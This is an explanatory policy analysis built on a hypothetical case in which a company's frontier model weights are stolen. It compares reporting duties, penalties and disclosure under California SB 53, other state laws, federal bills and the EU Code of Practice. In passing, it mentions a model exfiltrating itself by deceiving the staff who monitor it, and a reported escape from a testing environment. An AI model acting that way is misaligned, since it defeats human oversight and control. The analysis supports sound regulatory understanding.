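Suppose Larkspur, a private company in San Francisco, has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On Monday, December 7, 2026, its security staff discover that hackers have copied the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American and European thresholds. The hackers have not yet used the model to hurt anyone.

Larkspur cannot delete the stolen copy. Anyone who has it and enough computing power can run the model and train away its safeguards. A prompt report would still help a government warn likely targets, look for the thieves and check whether other developers have the same weakness.

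In one version of the case, Larkspur sells the model in the EU through a chatbot and an API. In the other, only employees in San Francisco use it, and Larkspur has no plans to sell it. Both versions can be run under four sets of law:

- the law in force in December 2026;
- a moratorium like the one of 2025, with no federal rule;
- the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026, as if Congress had passed it and its duties had begun;
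- Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, on the same assumption, with stronger state laws still standing. The example also assumes that the revision keeps the July bill's rules on incidents.

### What counts as a reportable incident

California requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the statute's text, reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Larkspur therefore owes California no report on December 7.

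SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for telling the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident, so SB 53 would not require Larkspur to warn anyone even if it feared that the thieves would attack someone within days.

The answer could change if the model had copied itself out by deceiving the staff who monitored it. SB 53 lists this kind of deception separately and does not require an injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

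New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the definitions in all three state laws as requiring actual harm, so theft alone would not be reportable, whatever the deadline. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) correctly describes all three laws as enacted, but on December 7 New York's is not yet in effect, and Illinois's probably isn't either.

Both federal proposals drop the harm requirement for theft. The June draft would require Larkspur to tell CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the July bill counts any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as an incident. Larkspur would have to report it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were at risk.

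The July bill's reporting period also begins as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Companies often learn that intruders reached a server well before they learn what the intruders took. Access alone would be reportable, so Larkspur could not wait for investigators to confirm that the intruders had copied the weights.

The EU's Code allows five days to report to the AI Office. Like the federal proposals, it covers theft before it causes any injury. If every deadline applied and Larkspur saw no imminent danger, it would have to report to the Under Secretary by Thursday, December 10, to the AI Office by Saturday, December 12, and to CAISI by December 22.

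### The result

The table assumes that the thieves have not yet hurt anyone.

| Law | Model | Who must be told, and when | What the public learns | Who can order a correction | Who can penalize silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force, December 2026 | Sold in the EU | AI Office, 5 days | No notice required | Commission, after evaluating the model | Commission |
| In force, December 2026 | Internal | Probably nobody | No notice required | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
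| Moratorium | Sold in the EU | AI Office, 5 days | No notice required | Commission, after evaluating the model | Commission |
| Moratorium | Internal | Probably nobody | No notice required | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| June draft | Sold in the EU | CAISI, 15 days; AI Office, 5 days | No notice required | US courts; Commission | Federal and state attorneys general; Commission |
| June draft | Internal | CAISI, 15 days | No notice required | US courts | Federal and state attorneys general |
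| Revised FRONTIER Act | Sold in the EU | Commerce Department, 72 hours; AI Office, 5 days | Anonymized figures in a yearly report to Congress | US courts; Commerce Department in an emergency; Commission | Federal and state attorneys general; Commission |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Internal | Commerce Department, 72 hours | Anonymized figures in a yearly report to Congress | US courts; Commerce Department in an emergency | Federal and state attorneys general |

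### What a moratorium would change

The rows for current law and for the moratorium are identical, because no state law in force requires a report of theft alone. They would differ if the theft led to someone being hurt. Suppose that in January 2027 criminals use the stolen internal model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Larkspur would have 15 days to tell California, and 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois if their laws had taken effect and covered the attack. Under a moratorium, no state could enforce its deadline, and the patient's family could only sue.

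Even without a moratorium, California's rule depends on Larkspur finding out that criminals used its model. The criminals would have good reason to hide this, and Larkspur can't monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computers. A duty to report that begins only after an injury is poorly suited to theft, because any report would come after a warning would have helped most, and Larkspur might never file one.

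A moratorium would also remove some less direct protections. If the hackers got in because Larkspur had skipped a precaution promised in its published safety framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though Larkspur had no duty to report the theft. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Larkspur could not assure the public after the theft that its weights were safe.

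The attorney general might learn of the theft from an employee. An engineer who thought the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon would have a good claim to SB 53's whistleblower protection. Under a moratorium, the state could probably no longer enforce that protection, so the engineer would be safer saying nothing.

### Whether Brussels has a claim

If Larkspur sells the model in Europe, a moratorium produces the outcome that critics of preemption predict. Larkspur must report the theft to the AI Office, the Commission can fine it for hiding the theft, and no American regulator has a similar right. This outcome is less certain if the developer has not signed the Code, because it could dispute whether the Act itself requires it to report theft.

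The EU's claim is much weaker for the internal model. Larkspur has never placed it on the EU market, and only staff in San Francisco use it, so the Act's safety duties probably do not apply. If the thieves put the weights online and Europeans downloaded them, the Commission's case against Larkspur would be little stronger, because Larkspur would not have supplied the model. The thieves might count as its provider, but the Commission would be unlikely to receive a report from them.

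A few changes to the facts would give the AI Office a better argument:

- The stolen model is a further-trained version of one that Larkspur already sells in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, the theft could then count as an incident involving the European product.
- Employees in Dublin use the model. Larkspur may then have put a system built on it into service in the EU.
- Larkspur plans to launch the model in Europe and has already notified the Commission. The AI Office would at least know that the model existed, although Larkspur could still rely on the Act's exclusion for testing and development before launch.

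The first of these may be fairly common, since developers often improve an existing model before training a new one from scratch. An internal model would most clearly escape the EU's rules if it were new and the company kept it for its own research. Such a model might also be the company's most capable.

In that case, Larkspur would have no AI regulator, but laws that apply to every business would survive a moratorium. If the hackers also took customers' personal data, Larkspur might have to notify those customers. A 2022 federal statute also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to require reports of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours. The agency's 2024 proposal would have covered most larger companies in critical sectors, including information technology. A rule that broad could apply to Larkspur, but it would not let the agency regulate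 how Larkspur assesses or limits the dangers of its models.

### What the federal proposals would add

The June draft would have preempted SB 53, but the government would have learned more about this theft under the draft than under SB 53. CAISI would have learned of the stolen internal model within 15 days, before anyone got hurt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, CAISI's director could also have required an extra audit after a critical safety incident, which might have found the weakness that let the hackers in.

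The fines would have been larger too. If Larkspur hid the theft for 100 days after the deadline, the draft's fine of $1 million a day could reach $100 million. The EU's limit of 3 percent of turnover would be $60 million for Larkspur. In California, failing to report one theft looks like a single violation, for which SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million. SB 53 sets no fine for developers with revenue of $500 million or less, although they too must report incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may be less stringent than the states', because state law doesn't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That could matter for a company with many violations.

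The revised FRONTIER Act would do more, because the federal deadline is shorter and the state laws would remain. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized the July bill for creating a channel for anyone to report an incident without protecting employees who used it, saying "they just can't keep their job afterward". If the revision has the same gap, California's SB 53 would partly fill it, because it protects covered staff who go to a federal authority. An engineer could then report a hidden theft to the Commerce Department and rely on state law if Larkspur fired them.

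After the theft, a court could order Larkspur under the July bill to follow its own security framework, and the Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Both measures would help protect Larkspur's other models, but neither would stop the thieves from running the copy they had.

None of the four sets of law would require Larkspur to tell the public. The July bill makes incident reports confidential and provides only for anonymized yearly figures, which go to Congress and the president starting in 2028. Yet when Representative Erin Houchin helped introduce the bill, she said that a recent escape from a developer's testing environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its anonymized yearly summaries begin in 2027.

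The EU is no more open. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, hope that incident logs and other documents kept under the Code will become a first empirical record of how frontier companies manage risk. But that record would stay confidential unless the AI Office or the companies published parts of it.

Outsiders might still find a clue if Larkspur rewrote its security rules after the theft. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, although Larkspur could redact details to protect its cybersecurity.

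### Treating a bill as law

In December 2026, not every theft of frontier weights has to be reported to the US government, though the last four rows of the table, read alone, might suggest otherwise. The June text was a discussion draft, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23 and is still pending there. The Under Secretary who would receive Larkspur's report would be a new officer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so the post will not exist unless Congress passes the bill or creates it some other way.

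A legislator who wrongly assumes that a federal reporting duty already exists may underestimate the risk of preempting state laws. Judging the current FRONTIER Act by its July version has the opposite effect, because that version targeted state laws that the revision would spare.

If Larkspur discovered the theft a month after the president signed the July bill, it might still have nowhere to send the report, because the bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the reporting system that developers must use.

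### Treating a notice to CAISI as a duty

Larkspur might well call CAISI the night it discovered the theft, since the government could help investigate. But no statute penalizes Larkspur for not calling. Neither the voluntary testing agreements that CSIS describes nor the White House's October demand for incident reports changes that.

The June draft would have legally required Larkspur to make the same call to the same office. Current law and the draft therefore differ in what happens if Larkspur doesn't call, and a table that lists only who receives reports would miss that difference.

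A voluntary federal standard can become binding through state law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's own incident rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route must tell the office, and then violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the federal standard. If CAISI issued guidance calling for reports of stolen weights, and California accepted it, Larkspur could bind itself to report a theft that it could keep secret under state law alone. Under a moratorium, California could not enforce that commitment, so the guidance would be voluntary again.
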